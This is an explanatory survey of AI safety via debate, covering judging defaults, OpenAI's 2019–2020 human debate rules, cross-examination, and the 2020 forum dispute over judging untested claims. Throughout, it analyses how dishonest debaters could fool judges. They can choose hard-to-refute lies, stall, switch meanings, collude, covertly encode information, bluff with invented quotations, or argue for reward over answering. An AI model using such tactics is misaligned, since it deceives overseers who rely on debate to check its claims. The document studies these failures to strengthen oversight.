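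The judge may not have to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read 23 bits: 20 to find the gate, and three for its output and two inputs. If the gate Bob picks is correct, Alice wins, even if there is an error elsewhere. This version of "claimant wins" is safe because the protocol assumes Bob can find any error.

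Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. They found that a wrong verdict can do more damage than a wrong label does in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where each one adds roughly one mistake in the long run. For any constant *d* above one, there are learning problems where the best learner gives at most *d* wrong answers if every verdict is correct, but *k* wrong verdicts may force every learner into a number of wrong answers proportional to *d* × *k*. They also stressed that a winning strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it.

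### A judge who can stay unsure

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled a judge who may still be unsure when the debate ends. Both debaters know every fact about the world, and each may reveal *N* of them but can't lie about them. The judge starts with correct odds and updates them after each fact. Each debater answers the question with a number between 0 and 1. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final credence wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

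The truth wins if the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, because either debater can then reveal all of them. If it depends on one more, the error can be as large as possible.

In one example of what goes wrong, a table holds fair coins, all covered, and the question is whether ten particular coins all landed heads. They did. Each debater may uncover six coins. Alice, who says yes, uncovers six of the ten. Bob, who says no, uncovers irrelevant coins. Four of the ten are still covered, so the judge's credence that all ten landed heads is 1/16, and Bob wins. Both debaters would do best to answer 1/16 from the start, although they know that the right answer is 1.

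A judge who considered Bob's choices would do better. A single tail among the ten coins would have refuted Alice's claim, and Bob had six chances to uncover one. Here *v* is zero and *r* is one for a competent opponent, so the undecided claim must be true. Kovařík and Carey's judge misses this because he treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them.

Now suppose the question is whether the number of heads among seven coins is odd, and each debater may still uncover six. The judge's credence stays at one half until all seven are visible. Either debater can prevent that by uncovering irrelevant coins, so the only optimal answer is one half. Kovařík and Carey count this as an error because the true answer is either 0 or 1, though under the 2018 rules a judge might have accepted it as a justified admission of ignorance.

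The same question becomes unstable if the coins are weighted and the judge expects nearly all of them to show tails. Each time a head appears, the judge assumes it is the last one, and so swings between near certainty that the number is odd and near certainty that it is even. Irving and colleagues had warned that debate isn't working if new statements still change the judge's mind at the end, and proposed asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. Kovařík and Carey offered another test: if swapping the order of the speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The four-pixel MNIST game without a committed lie does badly on this test. The honest debater won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. With a committed lie, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

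Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe unlikely problems that each have an equally unlikely fix, like the slow passport and the expedited service. When Bob reveals a problem, the judge's credence in the true answer drops to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If there are enough of these problems, Bob can keep revealing them until the debate ends.

Debate works better in the model when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The order of speakers then makes no difference, although the verdict can still be inaccurate if one debater has much more unused evidence than the other. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can work out when to stop. For example, if Bob's latest fact changed the odds by a factor of two and he has three turns left, he can change them by at most another factor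 of eight. If that isn't enough to move the judge's credence past the midpoint between the two answers, the judge can end the debate without waiting for Bob to resign.

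## Accept or challenge: OpenAI's debates between people, 2019 to 2020

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving had people at OpenAI debate physics puzzles in ordinary language. When a dishonest debater found a way to exploit the rules, the team changed them. *Writeup*, the team's long post from early 2020, describes the resulting rules, which require a debater to accept or challenge each objection the other raises.

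The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. Both understood the physics, and the judge did not. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, and the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) The team avoided puzzles that a single decisive argument could settle. They had trouble with one about slinky springs, because videos showed what the springs do but the debaters couldn't find a convincing explanation of why.

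The writeup explains why the team adopted each rule but doesn't report how often judges were right. Barnes told the AI safety podcast host Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The work is better evidence of how debates go wrong than of how well the final rules work.

### Why free-text debate failed

At first, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but many workers rushed. The team also tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the process was still unreliable.

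Dishonest debaters could often avoid the weak part of their argument. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges struggled to track which questions the debaters had answered.

A dishonest debater could also control how the debaters approached the puzzle by breaking it down in a misleading way. They would then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when they could only attack this argument than when they presented their own.

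Reading more carefully might not have helped the judge. Barnes asked Filan to imagine two physicists who each say the other's argument has a flaw. A listener who knows no physics can't tell which alleged flaw to look into, but the physicists know which one is real. So the team wanted the debaters' choices to lead the judge to the flaw.

### Ceding or challenging an objection

Each round of the structured debate went as follows:

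1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims supporting their position and may take up at most 250 characters, including the position itself.
2. Both debaters object to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. They may object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
3. Each debater cedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. If they cede an objection, it becomes part of the argument.
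4. If anyone has challenged an objection, one such objection becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.

The debate continues until no challenged objections remain or it reaches its depth limit, the maximum number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached. The judge may consult earlier rounds for context but should focus on the last one.

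The team had no settled rule for choosing among several challenged objections. They let the dishonest debater choose, so that a good result would not depend on a lucky choice.

A debater loses less by ceding an objection here than by resigning in the 2018 game. They lose that point, but may still win if the judge prefers the rest of their case. Challenging is riskier, because the whole debate may then depend on that objection. Some later experiments removed the choice. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their AI debaters that they were not allowed to concede.

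### Counting primes

The writeup demonstrates the rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice is dishonest and claims nine, and Bob objects that there are eight.

Alice says that five of her nine primes are no greater than 10 and four are above 10. The second count is correct, so Bob objects to the first and says it should be four. Alice challenges his objection, and the next round is about the primes up to 10.

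Alice now says that two of these primes lie "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. The three is correct, since 2, 3 and 5 are prime. If "between" includes 5, the two is also correct, since 5 and 7 are prime, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in the range.

Bob asks Alice which she meant. She says the numbers must be greater than 5 and at most 10, so he objects that there is only one such prime. The judge can confirm this by checking 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. If Alice had included 5, Bob would instead have objected that her two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10.

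### What the judge should infer

The judge of the prime debate can verify the last claim. A physics debate may end with claims the judge can't check, and the judge then has to consider what the debaters chose to dispute. If the debaters ceded every objection while there were still rounds left, the team told the judge to assume that:

- if the debaters had debated a ceded objection, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it;
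- there is no obvious objection to any other claim that the judge would probably have accepted.

The second assumption resembles the argument about the pixel that Bob could have revealed. Both are sound only if the opponent would probably have refuted a false claim (a high *r*).

The judge did not get these instructions when the debate ended at its depth limit. With no rounds left, a debater can't defend an objection, so the lack of one is weaker evidence for the claim.

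Barnes told Filan that a transcript may not convince a judge by itself. It becomes convincing if the judge assumes that every unchallenged answer is correct. This assumption is in effect the "claimant wins" default, which the team already knew could fail when an argument was too long for either debater to check.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study with human debaters, did not ask judges to treat an argument as proven when the other side failed to refute it. The paper suggested that debate might move in that direction as debaters improved and judges learned how skilled the debaters were. Those judges did not yet know *r* in the odds formula well enough to rely on it.

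### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues also told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. This was true in their trials because they had assigned one person to be honest, but two trained AI systems might both lie.

The assumption makes judging easier in two ways. If the judge finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled, that debater should lose, and the judge doesn't have to weigh the rest of their case. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true.

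Two dishonest debaters could exploit this by agreeing on something false. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy, as long as an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. Suppose Alice and Bob both lie, and Alice wins 90% of their debates. Bob can raise his chance of winning from 10% to more than 50% by becoming honest. Alice then wins less than half the time, so she does better by becoming honest too. So no pair of strategies in which either debater lies is an equilibrium, however the judge treats debates between two liars.

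The argument is about where training should end, but training may not reach that point. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, a debater who lies a little less than before may gain nothing, and so may never learn to be honest. A reader of the writeup suggested that partial improvement would earn some reward, because the debater who lies more often will tend to get caught first. But this depends on judges punishing lies about minor points, and the reader expected a debater in trouble to argue that the point was irrelevant.

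It also requires the judge to recognize a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, partly because a judge can't always establish whether the debater lied.

### Conceding for strategic reasons

Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions about ceded and missing objections were wrong. The right inference for a judge to draw from a concession depends on why debaters concede, which depends in turn on what they expect the judge to infer.

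They gave the example of a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning, who has a reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater has a reason to challenge the objection only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection would succeed 15% of the time if the debaters argued it out, and that the honest debater would still win 88% of the time after ceding it. Challenging it would give the honest debater only an 85% chance of winning, so it's better to cede. The judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the objection had a better than even chance of being accepted, when the real chance was 15%.

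More generally, let *c* be a debater's chance of winning after ceding an objection, and *q* the chance that the objection would win if debated. Challenging gives the debater a 1 − *q* chance of winning, so ceding is better whenever

*q* > 1 − *c*.

A debater with *c* = 0.88 should concede any objection with more than a 12% chance of being valid, while one with *c* = 0.3 should concede only objections with more than a 70% chance. A concession is therefore strong evidence for the objection if the debater is losing, and weak evidence if they are comfortably ahead. The instruction to treat a conceded objection as probably valid is safe only when *c* is at most 0.5.

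The instruction also changes what debaters do. If the judge thinks less of an argument once its author has ceded an objection, *c* might drop from 0.88 to 0.8. The honest debater should then challenge the objection with the 15% chance, but would still cede one with a 25% chance, and the judge would be wrong about that objection too.

Missing objections have the same problem. An honest debater who is 90% likely to win may hold back an objection with an 80% chance of success, because the other debater could challenge it and make the whole debate depend on it. The judge would then conclude that no good objection existed.

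Strategic concessions also conflict with the assumption that one debater is perfectly honest. The judge is supposed to believe whatever both debaters accept, but the honest debater in the example accepted an objection that was probably wrong. Barnes and colleagues left open how a judge should treat a ceded objection, a challenged one and a missing one. (Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, questioned the judging instructions more broadly later in 2020.)

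### Cross-examining a copy

A debater can rarely define every term in 250 characters, so even honest debaters will be ambiguous. The judge therefore can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous.

The team met this problem in a puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone takes up more room below the waterline after the air escapes, but the total volume of ice and air there doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant only the ice if the honest debater disputed that the displacement had increased, or the ice and the air if the honest debater disputed that the water would spill over.

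The honest debater could point out the switch, but the judge would have to compare two parts of the debate and follow some unfamiliar physics. In practice, pointing it out didn't work reliably.

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they would need, but there were far too many. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate. The team called this cross-examination.

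With AI systems, developers would save a copy of a debater each time it wrote something. The opponent could later ask that copy several times, perhaps ten, what it had meant, and show the judge whichever answer was most useful. The copy has no information about which part of its argument the opponent has attacked, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning.

In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air:

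- If the copy usually says the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step to the water spilling over, which requires the total displacement to increase.
- If the copy usually says the ice and the air, the opponent attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and doesn't sink.
- If the answers vary, the opponent shows the judge two that contradict each other.

If the copy refuses to answer, the opponent can rephrase the question and quote the refusals as evidence of evasion. The judge can compare the debater's answer with the claim they are defending now, instead of working out what a vague phrase meant several rounds earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes this method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and making it commit to whether a statement is true or false.

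Cross-examination also extends what debate can do in theory. Suppose Alice lies about the result of a very long computation. Bob wants to narrow down the error by asking for the computer's state at the halfway point, as in the search for a single prime in 2018. If the whole state is too large to write in the debate, Alice can describe it vaguely and change her account later. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice for a single bit of the state. If Alice has a fixed state in mind, Bob can find the half that contains the error and repeat the process until one step remains. If her answer about a bit changes, he can show the judge an earlier copy's answer.

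This expands the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, credit the result to Barnes and Christiano but note that it allows both debaters unlimited computing power.

The method also requires Bob to predict how Alice's copies will answer. The team reasoned that if both debaters were copies of one model, each would know everything the other knew. A reader objected that each copy might spend its effort on its own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters could share the model's internal activity as well as its weights, though this was still uncertain.

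People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, the debaters go back to an earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room. When Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

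The team had not yet tried this second version when they published it. A reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so a debater with less than a 50% chance of winning could gain by making a groundless accusation, even if a wrong guess lost the debate.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that cross-examination might leave the game without an equilibrium. Each debater wants to be unpredictable to the opponent but consistent with their own copies, and the opponent is a copy too. They compared this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose unless they make the same move. The argument that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters applies only if the game has an equilibrium.

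A cross-examined debater can still choose what to emphasize. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which the opponent either accepts each of the claimant's probability estimates or stops the debate to dispute one. The claimant wins if the opponent never stops the debate. By slanting the estimates too slightly to affect the outcome, the claimant can convey information about an unrelated question. Over many rounds, this can add up to a substantial amount of information.

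### Changes to the rules in 2020

In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* advertised for people who were very good at deception and thought they could beat the team's trained honest debaters. Judges would now have five minutes for the final round. The team screened for judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

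*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes further changes. Judges now decided which of two answers to a question was better, because "true" and "false" don't fit every statement. A standard example is "The king of France is bald", since France has no king.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring of claims about probability. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Under a simple win-or-lose rule, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time, because the higher estimate looks slightly more accurate whenever the event happens. They instead scored each debater on the probability given to what actually happened. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 on the honest one each time the event happens and loses about 5.3 each time it doesn't, so the honest debater scores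 better on average.

Another change dealt with stalling. A dishonest debater who sometimes gets to choose the subject of the next round can keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching anything the judge can decide. Barnes told Filan that she worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because debate would be unusable if most debates ended in a draw. Under the new rule, a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. If both are willing, one of them gets the choice at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can expect to regain those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

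## The 2020 dispute over how to judge untested claims

Barnes and colleagues told their judges what to infer when a debater conceded an objection or never raised one. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked more broadly how a judge should treat any statement that nobody has shown to be true or false. He posted it in July on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. Christiano and another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, replied within three days with their own rules.

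Demski accepted, for the sake of argument, that it's easier to point out a flaw than to build a misleading argument, but had doubts about the judge. A good judging rule has to make honesty the equilibrium and reward debaters for improving before they reach that equilibrium. A person also has to be able to follow the rule, both early in training, when the debaters argue badly, and late in training, when they argue well.

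### Voting for the likelier answer

The simplest rule is for the judge to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski wanted this rule to be enough but thought it failed both early and late in training.

Early on, having judges vote for the answer they believe rewards good arguments too little. People who judge school debates on familiar topics usually leave with the opinion they came with. If they voted on that opinion, a good argument that didn't change their minds would earn nothing. Even catching a lie might earn nothing, because when both debaters are unreliable, a lie by Alice about one point is only weak evidence for Bob's answer.

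Late in training, the judge may trust one debater too much. In the version Demski had in mind, Alice answers first and Bob has to give a different answer. Once Alice is good at the game, she gives the right answer, which leaves Bob with a wrong one. Suppose the judge knows that Alice is right 95% of the time, so the odds in her favour are 19 to 1. The rules make Bob disagree in every debate, so his objecting doesn't by itself change those odds. To make them even, he needs an objection that is 19 times as likely to come up when Alice is wrong as when she is right. Alice can therefore lie occasionally and still win most of the debates in which she lies, so the reward no longer discourages her from lying.

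A judge with a moderate amount of trust might avoid both problems, but Demski wanted to see an argument for that.

### Believing whatever goes unanswered

Judges of school debates often use a different rule. A statement stands unless someone refutes it, and the same applies to each refutation. Demski quickly rejected this rule because it favors whoever speaks last. If Bob makes the final statement, Alice can't answer it, so it stands whether or not it is true.

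A judge can still learn something from an unanswered argument. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used AI judges that were prompted to note dropped arguments, meaning claims that got no response, and to hold both sides to the same standard of proof. A judge can follow both instructions by counting Bob's silence as a weakness in his case without treating Alice's claim as proven.

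### The debater who won't show the working

Demski took the third candidate rule from the 2018 ruling on Hawaii. Under this rule, the first debater to state a falsehood loses. A falsehood is a statement the judge thinks is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither debater states one, the judge votes for the more likely answer. The rule looked promising at first because debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

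Demski illustrated the problem with a dialogue in which two debaters argue about the sum of a list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the sum is 92. The second asks for evidence, and the first replies that it has no incentive to provide any. The second then says that the sum is 91, with 50 in the first half of the list and 41 in the second. The first calls this a lie but won't say which number is wrong. It points out that the judge trusts the first speaker more, so it will win by default as long as it says nothing that can be refuted, and it does win.

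The second debater argued the way the designers of debate wanted, splitting the problem in half as in the 2018 search for a single prime. But the judge can't check 50 or 41 directly, and this rule doesn't let the judge assume that an unrefuted statement is true, so the subtotals earn no credit. They do add risk, because a debater who gives two subtotals along with the total has made three statements that might be false instead of one.

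Refusing to support a claim also lowers *r*, the chance that the judge refutes it if it's false. Suppose Alice claims that the list, which has eight numbers, adds up to 92, when the total is 91. If the rules make her give a subtotal for each half, at least one subtotal is wrong, and Bob can have that half split again to reach a pair of numbers the judge can add. Without that rule, Alice can keep quiet, which leaves Bob no smaller claim to attack, and the judge doesn't have time to add all eight numbers.

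### Christiano's depth rule

In his reply in Demski's thread, Christiano makes the judge's inference depend on how many rounds remain. If no rounds remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If *N* + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges any statement, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended their statements in a debate of *N* rounds.

Under this rule, giving subtotals helps Bob, the second debater. If Alice doesn't dispute his 50 and 41 while enough rounds remain to do so, the judge assumes that Bob could have defended both and adds them to get 91. Calling Bob a liar doesn't help Alice. She has to challenge one of the numbers, and the debate then moves to that number. Christiano added that a debater who justifies an answer wins if the other debater neither challenges that justification nor justifies their own answer.

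When Demski asked what happens to statements that somebody does challenge, Christiano pointed to the rules of Barnes and colleagues, under which the outcome of the whole debate then depends on the challenged point. He also described a revision in progress, in which the debaters would settle the disputed point and then return to the original question, where they could make new arguments or concede. A debater who had made a claim about the original question that they couldn't defend would eventually be penalized for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost on the disputed point.

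The depth rule relies on opponents being able to spot false statements, and Christiano accepted that they can't do this at the start of training. Even at the end of training, an unchallenged statement shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by challenging it.

Two incompatible statements can both pass this test. For example, two debaters might disagree about the sum of a thousand numbers, with time to halve the list only twice. One says the sum is 50,210 and the other 50,211. After two splits they are still arguing about 250 numbers, so the judge can't refute either. Christiano called it an open research question what a judge should infer from two answers that are both defensible at a given depth. In the meantime, OpenAI's team told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A claim doesn't help a debater much if its opposite would have seemed just as reasonable.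 The debater whose arguments are simple enough to settle in the remaining rounds usually wins.

With no rounds left, a judge who hears "X because of Y and Z" should accept it only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all obvious. Otherwise the judge relies on what they already believed. A cautious answer can therefore win. If the judge ends up 70% confident in X, "I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X".

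Demski also worried that a circular argument could be too long for a debater to expose. Suppose Alice argues that the ferry is running because the hotel is open, that the hotel is open because guests are arriving, and that guests are arriving because the ferry is running. If the debate ends before she gets back to the ferry, Bob can't show the judge that the argument is circular. Christiano replied that such an argument shouldn't be very convincing anyway, because the judge is unsure of the last claim and therefore of everything that depends on it.

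If an argument rests on eight independent claims and the judge thinks each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is 43%. Honest arguments lose credibility in the same way, so an honest debater has a reason to look for one that rests on few claims.

Demski and Christiano didn't fully agree on how much this mattered. Christiano thought more precise instructions for judges weren't a priority. Demski found the writeup by Barnes and colleagues helpful but still doubted that clever debaters would use factored cognition, which means breaking an argument into parts a person can check. A follow-up essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues for debate without relying on that assumption and proposes a different system of payoffs.

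### Debates of known length

In OpenAI's debates, the debaters knew how many rounds there would be, which Demski thought invited abuse. In the last round, a debater can make an indefensible claim because nobody can reply. One round earlier, they can make a claim that takes two replies to refute, and the same reasoning applies to each round before that.

The suggested remedy was to end the debate at random, with the same chance of ending after every statement. If that chance is 10%, a false statement escapes any reply one time in ten, whether it comes early or late, so a debater can no longer wait for a safe moment to lie. But random endings also cut off some honest refutations. A refutation that needs three more statements gets finished about 73% of the time (0.9³).

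Christiano's rule deals with the same problem by having the judge give late claims less credit, so a debater gains little by saving a doubtful claim for the end. The judge needs to know how many rounds are left to apply this rule. If the debate ended at random, the judge would have to use the expected number instead.

### Paying by the judge's probabilities

Kosoy wanted to keep the simple rule and let the judge give an honest opinion. If the debaters learn too little from this early in training, developers can train them on other data, such as debates between people.

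Kosoy suggested setting the rewards from the judge's stated probability that each answer is correct. If *p*₁ is the probability for the first debater's answer and *p*₂ the probability for the second's, the first debater receives *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second receives *p*₂ − *p*₁. For example, if the judge gives Alice's answer 70% and Bob's 20%, Alice receives 0.5 and Bob receives −0.5.

Two debaters who give the same answer both get zero. Demski objected that such a debate teaches them nothing and that training could stall before they found a good answer. Kosoy replied that a learning system scoring zero when it could score one should keep looking for something better, but agreed that debaters who give the same answer have no reason to look for flaws in it.

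The reward depends entirely on the judge's probabilities, so it doesn't help when the judge trusts the first speaker too much. Assigning one debater to argue "yes" and the other "no" removes that bias, since the judge can't know in advance which side is right. Demski thought this would greatly reduce the problems with honest judging, but the method requires questions with a fixed set of answers.

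Kosoy also noticed that letting both debaters choose their answers wouldn't remove the bias. As the answers improve, a judge may get used to giving high probabilities and stop reading carefully. So Kosoy sketched a version with four AI systems. Two each write an answer, and a coin toss that only those two can see makes one the proponent and the other its opponent. The proponent's reward is the probability the judge gives to its answer, and the opponent loses the same amount. The other two debate the answers without knowing how the coin landed, so neither can tell the judge which answer came from the proponent.

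*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training debaters with rewards based on how confident the judge is. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater arguing for it gets a small positive reward and the other debater gets a small negative one.

### Whether the judge will follow the rule

All of these proposals assume that the judge follows instructions. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* disputes this assumption when the debaters are very capable. In its example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" and Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to make a global catastrophe less likely, and argues that rewarding him will do more good than rewarding a correct sum. Bob may persuade a judge who cares about consequences.

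One reader replied that the judge could use Bob's information and still vote for 4. But Bob's argument is that a vote for him trains the system to volunteer more information of this kind in future. According to the essay, the problem should be smaller when questions have a fixed list of answers, or when the judge sees only one small step of the debate at a time. Default rules face the same pressure, because a debater who is about to lose over an undecided claim has an incentive to argue that this case deserves an exception.

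### What each default pays for honesty

If the judge does follow the rule, we can calculate how strongly each default rewards honesty. The comparison below illustrates this with invented numbers, which don't come from the 2020 discussion. As before, the judge never verifies a false claim or refutes a true one, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0.

If the opponent wins when the judge is undecided, Alice wins with a true claim only when the judge verifies it, which happens with probability *v*, and she never wins with a false one. If Alice wins when the judge is undecided, a true claim always wins, and a false one wins with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the probability that the judge refutes it. If the debaters split the reward when the judge is undecided, a true claim earns Alice an average of *v* + (1 − *v*)/2 = (1 + *v*)/2, and a false one earns her (1 − *r*)/2.

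With *v* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.8, Alice can expect:

| Who gets undecided claims | Reward for a true claim | Reward for a false claim | Gain from telling the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | *v* = 0.3 | 0 | *v* = 0.3 |
| Claimant | 1 | 1 − *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
| Split equally | (1 + *v*)/2 = 0.65 | (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.1 | (*v* + *r*)/2 = 0.55 |

The last column matters most for training because it shows how much Alice loses by lying. Here, that loss is largest when undecided claims go to the claimant. With *v* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, the order reverses, and Alice loses 0.9 by lying if undecided claims go to the opponent and 0.2 if they go to the claimant.

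More generally, if an undecided claim earns the claimant *p*, the gain from telling the truth is

*v* + *p*(*r* − *v*).

This grows with *p* when *r* is larger than *v* and shrinks when *v* is larger, so the best value of *p* is always 1 or 0. This matches the odds calculation, in which an undecided result favours the claim exactly when *r* exceeds *v*. The equal split never gives the largest gain, but it falls short by half as much as the wrong choice between 1 and 0.

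When two answers are exact opposites, Kosoy's reward is equivalent to setting *p* to the judge's credence. If half of all claims are true, that credence is about 0.78 in the first example, and the gain from honesty is about 0.69. This gain is larger than under an equal split, but only because the judge's credence is accurate. A judge who believes confident speakers would set *p* too high whenever a debater sounds sure.

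### How debaters would exploit each default

These calculations treat *v* and *r* as fixed, but debaters can change both.

Suppose undecided claims go to the opponent and Alice makes a true claim. The judge verifies it 30% of the time, so Bob wins the other 70% by attacking it, even if he never finds a flaw. If he confuses the judge enough to lower *v* from 0.3 to 0.1, he wins 90% of the time. Alice will learn to avoid true claims that are hard to prove. On the holiday question, she might talk about flight times, which the judge can look up, and leave out a better but less certain reason for choosing Alaska.

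If undecided claims go to the claimant, Bob gains nothing by attacking a true claim. But Alice can choose her lies, and some are much harder to refute than others. An *r* of 0.8 is only an average over false claims. Suppose one in ten has an *r* of 0.05, while the rest average about 0.88. The overall average is still 0.8, but a debater who learns to pick the hard ones wins 95% of the time with a lie, so the gain from telling the truth drops from 0.8 to 0.05. For those claims, the gain would be 0.3 if undecided cases went to the opponent and 0.175 if they were split equally.

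Developers could easily miss this if they measure *r* on false claims from untrained debaters. They may get 0.8 and decide to give the claimant the benefit of the doubt. Training under that rule then teaches the debaters to find the exceptions.

An equal split reduces the gain from both of these strategies, but it gives a losing debater a reason to stall, because they get half a point if the judge stays unsure and nothing if the judge rules against them. Kenton and colleagues tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, and the results were no better than training without a critic. They give few details, so it's hard to tell whether stalling was the cause.

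### When each default makes sense

Giving undecided claims to the opponent is reasonable when a debater could easily have proved a true claim. If Alice says that a program prints a certain number, she can supply code for the judge to run. The FAR.AI talk applies this idea to factual claims in general, which debaters are asked to support with evidence such as scientific papers or working code. If such evidence is normally available, *v* is high and its absence is suspicious. The rule can also make sense with a lower *v* if accepting a false claim would do far more harm than rejecting a true one. For example, a person deciding whether to run an unfamiliar program on an important computer might reject many safe programs to avoid running one that does serious damage.

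The judge should give the claimant the benefit of the doubt when a competent opponent would almost certainly have exposed a false claim. For example, Bob could have revealed a pixel or searched a written computation for an error. But the opponent must be just as likely to expose the false claims that trained debaters actually choose, and the claimant must have given enough detail for the opponent to attack. Otherwise, the first debater in the list-adding dialogue would be right to say "92" and nothing else.

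Splitting the reward is the cautious choice when developers don't know whether *v* or *r* is larger, or when the two are about equal. It also suits claims like the one about the covered coin, where a verdict for either debater would be arbitrary.

### Why a challenge needs support

When Bob says that Alice's second subtotal is wrong, he is making a claim too. If he wins whenever the judge can't verify her subtotal, only his claim gets the benefit of the doubt, so he can attack everything she says at no risk.

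When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, the critic learned mostly to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for "falsifiable checks" instead of general disagreement. They found that most failures came from critics or judges who accepted the other side's way of breaking down the problem, or who treated claims and examples as verification.

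A supported challenge needn't completely refute the claim. Bob might say that the second half of the list adds up to 41, not 42, which gives Alice a specific claim to dispute. If she has offered only a total, he should be able to ask for subtotals first, and she should lose the point if she refuses. Once she gives them, he shouldn't be able to win just by saying he isn't convinced.

Suppose undecided claims go to the opponent only if the opponent has offered a specific check, and otherwise go to the claimant. With *v* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.8 as before, suppose Bob can find a plausible check against 20% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If offering a check doesn't change the judge's chance of verifying a true claim, Bob's chance of beating a true claim falls from 70% to 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. A false claim wins only when Bob has no check to offer, which is 10% of the time. The gain from telling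 the truth is then 0.86 − 0.1 = 0.76, compared with 0.3 when any challenge will do.

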